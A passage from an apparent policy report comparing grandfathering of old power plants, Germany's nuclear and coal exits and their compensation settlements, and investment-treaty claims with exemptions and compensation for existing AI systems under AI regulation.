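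The US Government Accountability Office (2012) found that fossil-fuel units that had started running by 1978 still produced 45% of the electricity from all fossil-fuel units in 2010, and 75% of the sulphur dioxide. The exemption did not cause all of this difference, because many newer units burned natural gas, which contains very little sulphur, and some old plants would have survived without it.

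The evidence on investment is more consistent. In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004), List, Millimet and McHone studied manufacturing plants in New York State from 1980 to 1990. New Source Review was stricter in counties that failed federal air-quality standards, so they could compare similar plants under different rules. The stricter rules discouraged owners from modifying existing plants but did little to close dirty plants.

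In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that when the government enforced New Source Review more aggressively, owners of coal plants spent less on capital improvements at the plants most at risk of losing their exemption. The study found no clear effect on those plants' emissions. The evidence therefore gives more support to the fear that owners would put off investing in exempt plants than to the fear that they would let those plants become much dirtier to avoid a modification.

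The threat of enforcement may have led some owners to run their plants more cleanly in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, used each plant's past emissions and investments to estimate its risk of being sued. Just before the government sued in 1999, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose estimated risk was one standard deviation higher.

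### The long fight over modification

The Clean Air Act defines a modification as any physical or operational change that increases emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement from this definition. Utilities spent decades arguing that their projects were routine.

In the late 1980s, Wisconsin Electric planned to replace steam drums and other major parts at a coal plant whose units dated from 1935 to 1950. The company called this routine because it was replacing old parts with similar new ones. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1990, because the work was large and would keep the plant running well past its planned retirement. But the court found that the EPA had exaggerated the increase in emissions by assuming the renovated plant would run all the time.

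In 2003 the EPA tried to replace this case-by-case judgment with a fixed threshold. New equipment would count as a routine replacement if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit and did not change the unit's basic design. The owner of a $500 million unit could have spent $100 million on one project, and the same again on the next, without losing the exemption. An appeals court struck down the rule in 2006 because the Act covers "any physical change".

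The US government sued Duke Energy in 2000, and the two sides disagreed over how to measure an increase in a plant's emissions. Suppose a plant emits one tonne of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year because it often breaks down. If it runs for 7,000 hours a year after a renovation, its annual emissions rise by 40% while its hourly rate stays the same. Duke argued that only the hourly rate should count. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the EPA could use annual emissions for New Source Review, but the case did not settle until 2015.

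The AI Act is closer to Duke's position on this question. Selling an exempt hiring tool to a thousand new employers does not change the tool's design, so the tool seems to stay exempt even though it now affects far more people.

### Why the definition matters more for software

A coal plant can last fifty years, far longer than most AI products, which suggests that the AI Act's exemption will do less lasting damage than the one for power plants. But how quickly the group of exempt AI systems shrinks depends largely on what counts as a significant change, because companies rarely replace software all at once and instead update it every few weeks under the same name.

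Of the 1,900 additional exempt tools in the example, about 60 would still be exempt after five years if companies withdrew or significantly changed half of the remaining tools each year. If a narrow definition of "significant change" reduced that rate to 5% a year, about 1,470 would still be exempt.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that a substantially modified system is legally "new" and needs a new assessment. There is no obvious technical threshold for when a modification becomes substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied a similar question for general-purpose models and concluded that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest either testing how much the model's behaviour has changed or using a simpler indicator, such as the computing power or data used to alter it.

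A simple indicator is easier to apply but also easier to get around. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use computing power as an indicator. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This threshold has a similar weakness to the EPA's 20% rule. A developer can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of its training compute and stay below the threshold, just as a plant's owner could have stayed below the EPA's by rebuilding a boiler in stages.

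Testing a hiring tool's behaviour is a better way to judge whether an update is significant, but every update has to be compared with the same version. Suppose a regulator treats an update as significant if it changes more than 5% of the tool's decisions. A company could release ten updates that each change a different 3%, for a total of 30%, without any single update crossing the limit. If the regulator instead compares each new version with the one on sale on December 2, 2027, the second update crosses the limit, at 6%. Companies would need to keep a working copy of the 2027 version, which is easy with their own software and harder with a model they rent.

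A broad definition can instead discourage companies from making their systems safer. For example, a company may need to retrain an exempt tool that unfairly rejects older applicants. If the definition covered all retraining, the company would lose its exemption by removing the bias. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new risk controls and corrections after a product's release among the changes that can matter for a conformity assessment. Companies may well avoid such changes, just as the owners of the New York plants avoided modifications when the rules penalised them.

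Schnurr points to the test for software updates in draft EU cybersecurity guidance, which is whether an update creates new risks or increases existing ones. If the Commission used that test for exempt AI systems, a company could correct a fault without losing its exemption, but would lose it by adding video analysis. The company would still have to show that the correction hadn't made something else worse. In 2005 a US court struck down an EPA exemption for pollution-control projects partly because a project that reduced one pollutant could increase another.

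### Exemptions with an end date

An expiry date makes the definition of change less important, because every system has to comply eventually. It also gives companies less reason to rush a launch. Suppose compliance costs a company €2 million. A permanent exemption saves it all of that. A two-year exemption only postpones the payment, and the delay is worth about €0.3 million at an interest rate of 8%.

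Shavell's argument for sparing durable equipment from new rules also supports a temporary exemption more than a permanent one. The reason for the exemption is gone once the owner has had time to earn back the equipment's cost or would be replacing it anyway.

Under a 2001 EU directive, an old coal plant could avoid new emission limits if its owner agreed to run it for no more than 20,000 hours from the start of 2008 and to close it by the end of 2015. Several British plants closed on these terms. A limit on hours also stops an owner from exploiting the exemption by running the plant more. An AI law could similarly limit an exempt tool to its existing customers or to a set number of decisions, which would remove the advantage of signing up one customer just before the cutoff to qualify for the exemption.

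In 1990 Congress ended part of the US exemption by capping national sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones, and letting their owners trade permits to pollute. The first plants had to comply in 1995, 25 years after the Clean Air Act. Owners of old plants received most of their permits free, which reduced their losses without allowing total emissions to grow.

The main weakness of an expiry date is that lawmakers can move it. When the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, manufacturers could keep selling many devices approved under the old rules until May 2024, as long as they did not significantly change the devices. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, because too few bodies were available to certify devices. A company that expects an extension has little reason to prepare. The EU dealt with this problem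 partly by giving the extra time only to manufacturers that had applied for certification by May 2024.

Ending an exemption on a set date has little effect on AI models that earn most of their money before that date. Lawmakers would therefore have to apply the most important safety requirements immediately to a model that could help someone build a weapon, and limit its exemption to duties that can wait, such as paperwork.

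## Germany's nuclear exit and investments the state had encouraged

A government that gives existing assets a limited exemption may have to pay if it ends the exemption early, as Germany learned with its nuclear power plants. It promised their owners a fixed amount of further production in 2002, added much more in 2010, and closed eight reactors in 2011 after an accident in Japan.

### The extension and the shutdown

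In 2000 the German government agreed with the country's power companies to end nuclear power gradually, and a law of 2002 put the agreement into effect. Each plant received an allowance, the amount of electricity it could still produce before it had to close. The government calculated the allowances from a standard lifetime of 32 years, so that owners could earn back their investment and make a reasonable profit. The allowances totalled about 2,623 terawatt-hours, roughly what one reactor would produce in 262 years. The law set no closing dates, and a company could move an allowance from an older plant to a newer one.

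A later government wanted to keep nuclear power for longer while the country switched to other sources. On October 28, 2010, parliament voted to add more than 1,804 TWh to the allowances, enough for about twelve extra years for each plant.

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Five days later the German environment ministry gave notice of a moratorium, and the oldest reactors had to shut down for three months. A law of July 31 cancelled the 2010 additions and set fixed closing dates for the first time. Eight of the 17 reactors lost their right to operate in August, and the others had to close in stages by the end of 2022. (The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis.)

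E.ON, RWE and Swedish state-owned Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in Germany's highest court. The fourth big nuclear company, EnBW, did not contest the shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*.

### Why closing the plants was not expropriation

The companies argued that Germany had expropriated them, which would have entitled them to compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) rejected that argument. Under the German constitution, the state expropriates owners only if it transfers their property to itself or someone else, and Germany had closed the plants without acquiring anything. The court also held that an operating licence is not property, much as US courts have held for import and fishing permits.

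But German law also requires any restriction on property to be proportionate, and parliament has to consider owners' legitimate expectations, meaning their justified trust that the law they relied on would last. If a restriction would otherwise be too harsh, parliament should first try to soften it with an exemption or a transition period, and pay compensation only in exceptional cases. The payment can be less than the full loss, whereas a US court that finds a taking has to award "just compensation".

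The companies also argued that the 2011 law was irrational, because parliament had accepted the risk of nuclear power in 2010 and Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court agreed that there was no new evidence of danger but still upheld the exit. It reasoned that when an accident is very unlikely but could do enormous damage, society has to decide how much risk to accept, and parliament may respond when public opinion changes. It added that a change in public opinion alone often won't justify a sudden reversal that devalues protected investments.

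A government that restricted AI after an accident abroad could use the same reasoning, but it would have to convince a court that the restricted models could cause harm on a similar scale.

### Two losses that required relief

The court found that the 2011 law treated some of the 2002 allowances unfairly. Because of the fixed closing dates, Vattenfall would be unable to use about 46 TWh and RWE between 36 and 42 TWh, each equal to at least four years of one reactor's production. E.ON and EnBW had more capacity than they needed to use up their own allowances. Vattenfall and RWE could offer them their unused allowances, but with only two possible buyers they could not expect a fair price. The court saw no good reason to put two companies at such a disadvantage to their competitors.

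The 2002 allowances also had special protection because they were a form of transition relief. Parliament had granted them in return for ending the owners' unlimited right to run their plants, and had said the allowances would protect the owners' expectations. RWE had received a large allowance for a plant that was already closed, in exchange for dropping a damages claim against a regional government. The court held that a legislature can cut such relief short only if keeping it would seriously harm important public interests, and that a new political view of the risk is not enough.

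This rule matters for any AI law with a time-limited exemption. If the German parliament let existing models stay on sale for five years and then withdrew the exemption after two, it would need stronger reasons than if it had never promised the five years. Lawmakers could make an early withdrawal easier to justify by stating in the original law what evidence of danger would end the exemption early.

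The other loss was money that owners had spent on their plants because of the 2010 extension. RWE, for example, argued that without the extension it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011, with no further upgrades. Parliament had announced that Germany would rely on nuclear power for longer, so the court thought the owners had good reason to feel encouraged to invest and did not have to expect the same parliament to reverse itself within months. Because the legislature had created this expectation, the court held that lawmakers could not ignore the wasted spending, however good their reasons for the exit.

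The court protected only investments made between parliament's vote on October 28, 2010 and the moratorium notice of March 16, 2011. The governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement a year before the vote, but anyone who invested because of that announcement did so at their own risk. The court also noted that a bill can weaken trust in the existing law as soon as the government introduces it, even though investors can't yet rely on the new law until parliament passes it.

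Owners received nothing for the profits they had expected from the twelve extra years. The court reasoned that parliament had granted the extension for its own policy reasons, that the owners had given nothing in return, and that the extension had lasted only a few months. If an owner had spent €50 million on an upgrade expecting €400 million in profit, it could recover at most the €50 million.

The economic case for refunding even that much is disputable. The extension was controversial from the start, so a cautious owner could have waited before spending. Kaplow's argument about moral hazard counts against a refund. But parliament wanted these investments, so Logue's argument about broken promises supports one.

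### The failed law and the settlement

The court gave parliament until June 30, 2018 to fix both problems, and the exit continued in the meantime. Parliament passed a law in July 2018, with expected payments of up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. Under that law, companies would not have learned the exact amounts until 2023.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) held that that law never took effect. Parliament had made its entry into force conditional on the European Commission either approving the payments or issuing a binding statement that they needed no approval, but Commission officials had sent only an informal letter.

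The court added that the law would have been inadequate anyway, because it required companies to try to sell their unused allowances on fair terms before they could claim compensation. *A Battle on Two Fronts* (Páez-Salgado, 2021) explains that companies would have had to negotiate without knowing which terms the government would later accept as fair, and could have lost their compensation if they guessed wrong.

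The government then negotiated a contract with all four companies and signed it on March 25, 2021. The table uses the exact sums in the contract, which the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, published as *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021).

| Millions of euros | For unusable 2002 allowances | For spending after the 2010 extension | Total |
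|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The widely reported total of €2.43 billion is therefore correct. Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn to close nuclear plants* (2021) gives a higher figure because it includes €181 million that E.ON paid Vattenfall for some of its allowances. About 94% of the state's money compensated companies for the relief it had promised in 2002 and then cut short, and only 6% was for investments it had encouraged in 2010.

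The state valued the lost production at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, based on market conditions at the time of the settlement. The companies gave up any claim to interest since August 2011. At 3% annual interest, €2.43 billion paid ten years late was worth about €1.8 billion at the time of the shutdown.

### Why the companies got so much less than they claimed

The companies' losses were widely put at about €19 billion before the 2016 judgment. DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* (2016) breaks this down into €8 billion for E.ON, €4.7 billion for Vattenfall and €6 billion for RWE, though analysts estimated the RWE figure. The settlement came to about 13% of the €19 billion.

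Most of the gap between the companies' claims and the settlement probably comes from the 2010 extension. The court let the state cancel more than 1,804 TWh of additional production without paying for it, while the settlement covered about 74 TWh of the 2002 allowances. E.ON could use all its 2002 allowances, so it received only about 0.5% of the loss it had claimed, while Vattenfall received about 30%.

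The settlement was still larger than some had expected. Patrick Graichen, then head of the think tank Agora Energiewende, estimated in 2016 that the judgment would cost €1 billion to €2 billion at most, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit*. The second defeat in court may have weakened the government's bargaining position, and the government was also paying to end several other lawsuits, including an international one.

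### Vattenfall's treaty claim

An investment treaty is an agreement in which countries promise to protect each other's investors. It usually lets a foreign investor take a claim against the government to independent arbitrators instead of the local courts. Vattenfall used the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments. E.ON and RWE could not use it against Germany because they were German companies.

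Most investment treaties forbid governments from expropriating investors without compensation, and many extend this to indirect expropriation, where a measure destroys an investment's value without transferring ownership. They usually also require fair and equitable treatment, which can include respect for expectations that the government created. Some treaties treat a broken promise to a particular investor as a breach of the treaty.

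Vattenfall filed its claim in May 2012 at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, and asked for €4.7 billion. It alleged five breaches, including expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination, according to ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021). The arbitrators said the case was about whether owners should be paid for closing plants early, not whether Germany should have nuclear power. The settlement required Vattenfall to drop the claim, and the case ended in November 2021, after more than nine years, without a decision on payment.

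It is unclear how much Vattenfall gained from its treaty claim. RWE had no such claim but received the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour, so the claim does not seem to have won Vattenfall a better rate than RWE's, though pressure from the case may have raised the rate for both. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argued that Germany paid far too much, because investors' claims are usually inflated and Vattenfall could not have expected much more even if it had won. But the Constitutional Court had already ordered relief, so Germany would have owed Vattenfall something even if Germany had won the arbitration.

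An EU company like Vattenfall would find it harder to bring a treaty claim against Germany today. Germany maintains that EU law rules out treaty arbitration between an EU investor and an EU member state. RWE dropped its claim against the Netherlands over a coal exit after German courts ruled against the company, according to IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*. Investors from outside the EU don't face this obstacle. A Swiss company, for example, has a pending claim against Germany over a coal plant (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 3*, 2024). Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, but the treaty protects investments made before then for another twenty years.

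### When an AI investor could use a treaty

A foreign investor in AI infrastructure can bring a treaty claim only if its home country has a treaty allowing such claims with the country where it built, and many pairs of countries don't have one. A South Korean company that owned a data centre in the United States could bring a claim under the two countries' trade agreement, but a German or Japanese company could not, because neither country has a treaty with the United States that allows it. The investor also needs something that counts as an investment, such as a building or a local subsidiary. A developer that only sells online access to its model from abroad would probably not qualify.

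A company can't wait until a ban is coming to move its assets to a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost a case against Australia in 2015 because it had reorganised its business when a dispute over plain cigarette packaging was already foreseeable.

The investor would then have to show that the government broke the treaty, and a large loss does not prove that. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a fuel additive. The arbitrators held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose, with proper procedure, is not normally an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to adopt it. A cap on training that covered every developer would be fairly safe under this test. A government would be more likely to lose if it had promised a foreign company that its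 data centre could train models of any size.

National security could defeat the claim anyway. Under the US–Korean agreement, arbitrators have to accept a security defence whenever the government raises one.

### Promises in a US contract

The closest American counterpart to the German case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s many savings banks were failing, and federal regulators had insured their deposits. To avoid paying depositors, the regulators encouraged healthier investors to take over failing banks. If a bank owed $100 million and had assets worth $80 million, for example, the regulators agreed that the buyer could count the missing $20 million as "goodwill" towards its required capital and write it off over decades.

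Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989. Some of the buyers suddenly had too little capital, and regulators seized two of the three banks in the case. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the leading opinion, Justice David Souter reasoned that the regulators had promised to bear the cost if Congress changed the law, not that Congress would leave it alone.

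As in Germany, companies that won their case did not necessarily recover all the profits they had expected. The third bank, Glendale, first won about $909 million. The Federal Circuit rejected that award and later upheld one of about $381 million, based on the costs Glendale had incurred because of the broken promise.

However, the savings banks' claims rested on contracts, while the German reactor owners could rely on an act of parliament alone. US courts presume that a law sets policy and does not create a contract, because legislatures would otherwise find it hard to change the law. A US company that invested because a law encouraged it would therefore usually have to bring a takings claim, which would be unlikely to succeed.

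### Encouraging AI companies and warning them

Governments have encouraged AI companies to build. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, called for rapid construction of data centres. Under *Winstar*, such a plan would create no right to damages because it is not a contract. It would probably fail the German test too, since the German court refused to protect investments that companies made in reliance on a coalition agreement before parliament had voted.

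A developer would have a much stronger claim if the government had promised compensation in a contract. Suppose a federal agency leases land for a data centre and promises in the lease to cover the developer's losses if a later law prevents large training runs there. Congress could still pass the law, but the government would have to pay for those losses.

The German approach can also apply to a developer that builds in stages. Suppose it spends €300 million before parliament passes a law to promote large AI data centres, €200 million between the vote and the government's announcement of a pause, and €100 million after the announcement. Parliament then bans the training runs for which the developer built the site. Only the €200 million would be protected. If the developer could sell what it bought with that money for €150 million, its loss would be €50 million, and it would recover nothing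 for the profit it had hoped for.

A clear official warning can therefore save the state money. In Germany, the moratorium notice ended the owners' protected expectations more than four months before the law changed. A government that may later restrict dangerous models could issue such a warning while still encouraging construction, as long as it specifies what the encouragement covers. A law that promotes data centres gives their owners reason to expect that they can finish and use the buildings, but much less reason to expect that they can train any model they like, especially if the law includes a warning that safety limits may follow.

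## Paying coal plants to close

When Germany turned to cutting emissions from coal after deciding to phase out nuclear power, the government first planned to charge plant owners but ended up paying them. In March 2015 the economy ministry proposed a climate levy on older power plants that emitted more carbon dioxide than a set allowance. Nearly all the cost would have fallen on plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal that produces more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than hard coal. Within four months the governing parties had dropped the levy and agreed to pay lignite plant owners to keep some plants idle.

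### From a levy to a payment

Under the proposed levy, according to *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019), a plant just over 20 years old could have emitted 7 million tonnes a year per gigawatt of capacity without paying. The allowance fell with age, to 3 million tonnes for plants over 40. Emissions above the allowance would have cost up to €20 a tonne. The average lignite plant emitted 7.5 million tonnes per gigawatt, so a one-gigawatt plant over 40 years old emitting at that rate would have owed up to €90 million a year. The average hard coal plant emitted 3.4 million tonnes per gigawatt and would have owed little or nothing.

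Industry, trade unions and some politicians protested. The ministry softened the levy on May 19, but four days later the mining and energy union IG BCE proposed putting lignite plants into a paid reserve instead. The coalition agreed in early July. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Climate levy*, the owners would receive €1.61 billion for shutting down 2.7 gigawatts of capacity and keeping it on standby for emergencies. That is about €600,000 per megawatt, and electricity users would cover the cost through their network fees.

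RWE, which owned most of the affected plants, gained a lot from the change. Sen and von Schickfus estimate that the levy would have cut its profits by about 18%. Closing plants for the reserve would have cut profits by 5%, but the payment more than made up for that.

### Whether investors had expected to be paid

Sen and von Schickfus used share prices to find out what investors had believed, since different beliefs should have produced different reactions. They compared RWE and E.ON shares with the German stock market over 90 trading days to establish their usual pattern, then measured how far the shares departed from it in the five days around each announcement. The third stage began in August 2015, when the press reported that the payments might break EU limits on state aid to companies.

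| What investors believed beforehand | Levy proposed | Payment proposed | Payment in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal closures don't matter | No change | No change | No change |
| Closures matter only once a policy appears | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Owners will lose money and nobody will pay them | No change | Rise | Fall |
| Owners will lose plants but receive compensation | No change | No change | Fall |
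| Average change at RWE | +1.2% | −0.7% | −10.2% |
| Average change at E.ON | +1.1% | −1.9% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last column were statistically significant, so the results match the fourth belief. Trading in electricity futures jumped on the day of the first press report, which suggests that investors had not known about the levy before then. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that shareholders took the risk of closure seriously but had assumed that somebody would compensate the companies.

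The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because it comes mostly from one week. RWE had published disappointing earnings the day before the August report, and correcting for them makes its fall that week much smaller. E.ON's shares did not move. RWE then lost 15% and E.ON 22% around September 14, when the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

A few days earlier, a government-commissioned study had found that nuclear companies had set aside too little money for dismantling reactors and storing waste. Sen and von Schickfus checked whether this news had lowered share prices by looking at EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants that the levy would have affected. Its shares didn't fall, but public bodies owned nearly all of EnBW, so the shares rarely traded and were a poor guide to what investors thought.

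The sizes of the September falls also fit the nuclear news better. E.ON fell further than RWE and had more nuclear power. Older lignite plants made up only 8% of E.ON's capacity, compared with 31% of RWE's, and E.ON was not due to receive any of the reserve money. The study estimates RWE's loss at around €2 billion, more than the government had offered to all the lignite companies together. Investors may have feared that the levy would return, as Sen and von Schickfus suggest, but some of the fall probably had nothing to do with coal.

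Another possible reason investors did not react in March is that they expected the levy to fail, but did not expect a payment in its place. In either case, they did not think shareholders would bear the loss, and they were right. The Commission approved the payments in May 2016.

Sen and von Schickfus warn that investors' expectations of compensation can be self-fulfilling. If share prices already reflect expected compensation, refusing it causes a sudden loss, which gives a government worried about financial stability a reason to pay. AI infrastructure could create the same problem if its lenders assume that no government would let a safety rule cause large defaults.

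### Negotiated payments for lignite

In 2018 the German government set up a commission of unions, energy companies, environmental groups and coal regions to plan a full exit from coal. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) says the commission wanted to avoid lawsuits like those that followed the nuclear exit. A law of July 2020 set 2038 as the deadline and treated hard coal and lignite differently.

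The government negotiated with the lignite owners. Two groups owned most of the plants, too few for a competitive auction, and the plants stood beside mines that would have to close with them. The government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG, which operates in eastern Germany, €1.75 billion, but published no formula for these amounts. In a negotiation like this, the owner knows much more than the government about what its plants would have earned.

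There is some evidence that the price was too high. In *Stranded Asset Risk and Political Uncertainty*, Breitenstein, Anke and colleagues simulated the future earnings of German coal plants and estimated that a 2038 exit would reduce their value by €2.6 billion. That estimate covers hard coal as well as lignite, while the €4.35 billion was for lignite alone. But the government planned to spread the payments over 15 years, and at an interest rate of 5%, equal yearly instalments would be worth about €3.0 billion at the start. Part of the money was also for restoring mines, which the simulation did not value. So the government probably overpaid, but by less than the headline figures imply.

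The European Commission doubted that the sums were proportionate and opened an investigation in March 2021. It approved RWE's payment in December 2023 and LEAG's in 2024. By then Germany had changed LEAG's payment so that up to €550 million depended on whether its plants would still have been profitable when they had to close. This is a sensible way to pay only for losses that a rule causes, because nobody has to forecast electricity prices fifteen years ahead.

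RWE's later behaviour also suggests that its plants were losing value anyway. Breitenstein and colleagues estimated that moving the exit forward to 2030 would cost the whole industry another €11.6 billion. Yet in 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite by 2030 without extra compensation. The price of EU emission permits had risen steeply since 2020, which made the last years of coal power look much less profitable.

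### Reverse auctions for hard coal

Many more companies owned hard coal plants, so Germany could make them compete in a reverse auction, where sellers offer prices and the buyer accepts the lowest. Each owner submitted a secret bid stating how much it would accept per megawatt to stop burning coal. Winners received the amount they had bid and could convert their plants to another fuel. Owners of small lignite plants could join from the third round.

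The table covers five of the seven auction rounds. Its figures come from Scott and colleagues and from the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that ran the auctions, in *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) and *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

| Round | Megawatts wanted | Megawatts bought | Highest bid allowed (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
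| 1, September 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 6,047 to 150,000, average 66,259 |
| 2, January 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0 to 59,000 |
| 3, April 2021 | 2,480 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 0 to 155,000, average 102,799 |
| 4, October 2021 | 433 | 533 | 116,000 | 75,000 to 116,000 |
| 7, 2023 | 542 | about 280 | 89,000 | 45,000 to 85,200 |

Over all seven rounds, the government bought out 41 facilities with about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity. The economists Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen found that the first five rounds cost around €700 million for 10 gigawatts (Hertie School, *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros*, 2023). That is about €70,000 per megawatt, less than an eighth of the 2015 reserve's price, which also covered standby service.

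Competition was one of several reasons for the low prices. Carbon prices and stricter pollution standards were making coal less profitable, and the maximum bid fell over time. From the fifth round, the regulator could also close the oldest plants without payment if too few owners took part. Bids in the last round fell 262 megawatts short of the target, so the next plant on the regulator's list, an EnBW unit of nearly 780 megawatts, lost the right to burn coal without compensation. A successful bid could have earned EnBW up to €69 million at that round's maximum price.

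The results varied with what owners expected. Scott and colleagues think the second round was so cheap because bidders did not expect a third and were afraid of missing out. The third round attracted too few bids, so even an owner asking for the maximum won. Winners are paid what they bid, so an owner who can guess the other bids has a reason to ask for more than its plant is worth.

### What the auctions bought

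Ember's *Loss-Making Coal Plants Awarded €317m* argues that the first round paid for plants that were already unprofitable. The auctions may also have kept some of them open. Scott and colleagues estimate that keeping a coal plant available costs €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt a year, before it burns any fuel. The average first-round payment would cover one to two years of that, so an owner who planned to close a plant in 2019 could gain by waiting for the auction. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have waited but most did not, since they might not win. This is moral hazard at the end of an asset's life, when the prospect of payment delays closure instead of encouraging construction.

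Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* says that weak competition in later rounds may have made the government overpay, because winners bid the maximum allowed. But the consultancy also thinks the maximum was too low after electricity prices soared in 2021 and 2022. Both can be true of different plants, because the maximum constrained what owners could bid, and an owner's real loss could have been above or below it.

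The auctions also closed some modern plants before older, more polluting ones. The regulator ranked bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide, using each plant's past emissions per megawatt of capacity. Suppose the owner of a modern plant bids €90,000 per megawatt and the plant emits 4,500 tonnes a year for each megawatt, while the owner of an old plant bids €60,000 and that plant emits 2,000 tonnes because it seldom runs. The modern plant's bid ranks first, at €20 a tonne against €30, even if the plant emits less per unit of electricity. In the first round, three units that had opened in 2014 and 2015 made up about half of the capacity bought. Older plants then ran more to replace them. Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen found that this raised the carbon intensity of the remaining plants by 2% during the energy crisis.

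By January 2023, owners of 12 units with 4,166 megawatts, about 40% of the capacity bought by then, had announced a temporary return to the market because Germany was short of gas. Even so, the programme looks cheap. Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen estimate that the closures could avoid about 300 million tonnes of emissions, or roughly €2.30 a tonne. If half of those emissions would have stopped without the auctions, the price would still be under €5, when EU permits cost more than €80 in early 2022. (Germany also has to cancel permits that the closed plants no longer need, or other polluters can use them.)

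### Notice instead of money in the Netherlands

The Dutch government announced in 2017 that it would ban coal power from 2030, and parliament passed the law in 2019. Three of the country's plants had opened only in 2015 and 2016. Their owners could keep burning coal until 2030 and then switch to a fuel such as biomass, but received no compensation for the ban. The Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop almost immediately, and its owner, Vattenfall, received €52.5 million. In *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues put Dutch compensation at about $0.2 billion in total.

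RWE and Uniper, which each owned one of the new plants, sued in the Dutch courts. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague ruled against them. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property but found it proportionate, given the long transition. It also thought the companies should have foreseen, when they decided to build, that the state might restrict coal if they did not cut their emissions.

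Both companies also brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2021, and RWE asked for about €1.4 billion. Uniper agreed to drop its claim in 2022 as a condition of a rescue by the German state. RWE dropped its own after losing in the German courts. The arbitrators therefore never decided whether ten years' notice was enough.

The Dutch state did promise compensation when it acted quickly. It limited the plants to 35% of their capacity from January 2022 and offered to cover the owners' losses from that limit. It lifted the limit in June that year because of the gas shortage.

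The Netherlands saved money by giving coal plants long notice, but the newest ones could keep polluting until 2030. Winners of the first German auction, by contrast, had to stop selling coal power within months. A ten-year delay would make restricting a dangerous AI model pointless, because the model and its chips would be out of use before the restriction took effect.

### Whether coal exits need compensation

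Nacke and colleagues counted 43 countries that had promised to end coal power by a particular date. They found compensation policies in 23 of them, and in South Africa, which had set no date. They estimated total compensation at $209 billion, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion. Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea account for $191 billion of it.

Much of this money may never be paid. About $107 billion of it is for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa under partnerships with richer countries, which had committed only $25 billion. The rest is an estimate of what would follow if the partnerships continued. Counting only committed partnership money would reduce the worldwide total to about $127 billion.

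Plant and mine owners get a fairly small share of the money. Outside the partnerships, about 65% goes to regional development, 23% to coal companies and 6% directly to workers. The companies' $23 billion is 11% of the worldwide total, so the study provides much more evidence about support for coal regions than about paying investors.

Countries with more ambitious plans tend to pay more. Nacke and colleagues measure ambition by the emissions a country avoids by closing plants before their usual retirement age. The relationship remained when they controlled for national wealth, the size of the coal industry and access to foreign money. On average, governments planned to pay $37.50 for each tonne of emissions avoided.

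They then used this average to estimate what it would cost to compensate China and India. Closing coal plants fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would avoid about 86 billion tonnes in the two countries, which comes to about $3.2 trillion at $37.50 a tonne. A 2°C target would cost $2.4 trillion. The estimates are very uncertain, with a range of $1.7 trillion to $6.9 trillion for the 1.5°C target. The average price also comes mostly from Europe and a few unfinished partnerships, so it may not apply to China.

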